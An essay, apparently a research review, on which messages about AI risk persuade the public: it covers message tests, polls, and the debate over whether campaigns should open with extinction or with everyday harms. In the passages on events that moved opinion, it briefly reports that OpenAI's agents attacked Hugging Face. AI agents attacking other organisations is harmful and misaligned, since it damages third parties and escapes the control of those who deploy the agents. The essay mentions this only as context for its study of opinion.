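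The issue of jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. The difference may be national, or it may come from the method, since one test asked people to choose the most compelling line and the other looked at whether they acted after reading about a problem. Seismic's focus groups suggest another reason for caution: people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

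Neither test had a separate theme for the power of AI companies. The closest theme was inequality in the American test, which did poorly overall but best among people aged 25 to 34. In ordinary surveys, distrust of AI companies' leaders appears to be more common than fear of the companies' power. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that only 41% saw technology companies' concentration of power as a serious threat, fewer than for most other dangers in the survey.

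There is less evidence about who should deliver a warning. In spring 2023, a YouGov question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and 69% of Americans supported one. YouGov didn't test a version without the leaders, so the result can't show how much mentioning them affected support. In Seismic's test, messages about jobs and children worked better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus or to what other people think. This is a reason to doubt that "experts agree" is a persuasive message, but the test didn't compare speakers. A proper test would randomly attribute the same warning to a scientist, a chief executive, a former employee or a parent, and count how many people act on each version.

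### Whether to open with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people can picture, such as lost jobs and children's attachments to chatbots. They give three psychological reasons for not opening with extinction. Reminders of death make people defend the beliefs they already hold. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like "AI 2027" feels unrealistic to them. Finally, people engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover is hard to relate to.

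They also cite Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI risk in May 2023, but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot. They acknowledge that search data are a crude measure, since people search for what is in the news.

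Their plan will work only if laws about everyday harms also help against larger ones. A law to protect teenagers from chatbots, for example, might require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with those powers could later use them on far more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that legislators could instead settle for parental controls, satisfy the public and leave the rest of the industry alone.

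That possibility is the best argument on the other side, and it is why ControlAI campaigns on extinction alone. A campaigner who talks about jobs while privately worrying about extinction also risks looking dishonest when the real aim comes out, and opponents who already accuse the movement of astroturfing would use that against it.

The psychological explanations are less well supported than the test results. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that fear of death works this way for AI. Their claim about personal relevance also fits poorly with *What's scaring people about AI?*, an October 2025 study by Travis M. that compared 16 concerns. More than half of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried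 them most. Personal stakes may help motivate people to act, but people can clearly worry about something that hasn't affected them.

Average results may also matter less to a movement than to an advertiser, because a campaign can grow from a few thousand committed volunteers even if its message has little effect on most listeners. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of death moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they regard its members as unusual. The tests would need to measure who is still active six months later, as well as which message people preferred at the time.

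The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and helped to change opinion, is a precedent for talking about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the threat wasn't abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that is why the film worked, extinction warnings should become more effective as AI causes visible accidents. Both message tests took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so somebody should repeat them.

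For now, a campaign that wants many signatures for general regulation has good reason to open with jobs, children or the environment. There is much less evidence to guide a campaign for an international ban, because people weren't asked to support one in either test. Organisers may not have to choose a single subject, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms.

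### What moved opinion

The clearest change in American opinion came between December 2022 and the following summer, when the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, Yudkowsky published his TIME article, and the two best-known open letters appeared. Any of these could have caused the rise, and their timing doesn't show which did.

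Concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose only from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, although *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and some of ControlAI's most popular videos came out in between. The publicity may still have worked, because Pew asks about AI in daily life. Readers of the book could have become terrified of superintelligence without changing their answers.

Dramatic events haven't consistently changed public opinion either. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September after a week of warnings. Coxon's resignation was both an event and an act of advocacy, so the effects of events and advocacy are hard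 to separate even in principle.

American liberals have become more worried about extinction but conservatives have not, so incidents alone probably don't explain the change in opinion. Signals from politicians are a plausible reason for the difference, since Donald Trump rejected new guardrails while Bernie Sanders proposed a ban. But liberals and conservatives also follow different news, and YouGov's comparison begins in 2023, so part of the gap may have opened before either man took up the issue.

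Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users had the most positive views. Yet in YouGov's poll on nine extinction threats, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. These findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still be unnerved by how good it is. Frequent users may also follow AI news more closely and so have heard more warnings.

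Comparisons between countries suggest that experience and events only partly explain public attitudes to AI. *What does the public think about AI?*, a poll review from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States. People can therefore react quite differently to much the same technology, depending on what they expect it to do for their country or their income.

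Researchers would get better evidence by surveying the same people repeatedly. Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults about AI in 2024 and again in early 2025, with about 5,600 respondents in the second round. Repeated rounds show when opinion changed, but researchers need to re-interview the same people to learn who changed their minds and what those people had seen. If an AI system causes an accident while a survey is under way, researchers can also compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after.

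Until an emergency comes, these methods would still be a poor measure of how much people care. In a discussion published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI, too, would become a leading issue only through a crisis.

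Campaigners could measure their own influence more easily. ControlAI, for example, could choose by lottery which districts see its adverts first. It could then compare survey results and the number of messages to Congress from those districts with those from the rest. This would show whether the adverts had changed anything, because AI incidents and new chatbots would affect both groups alike.
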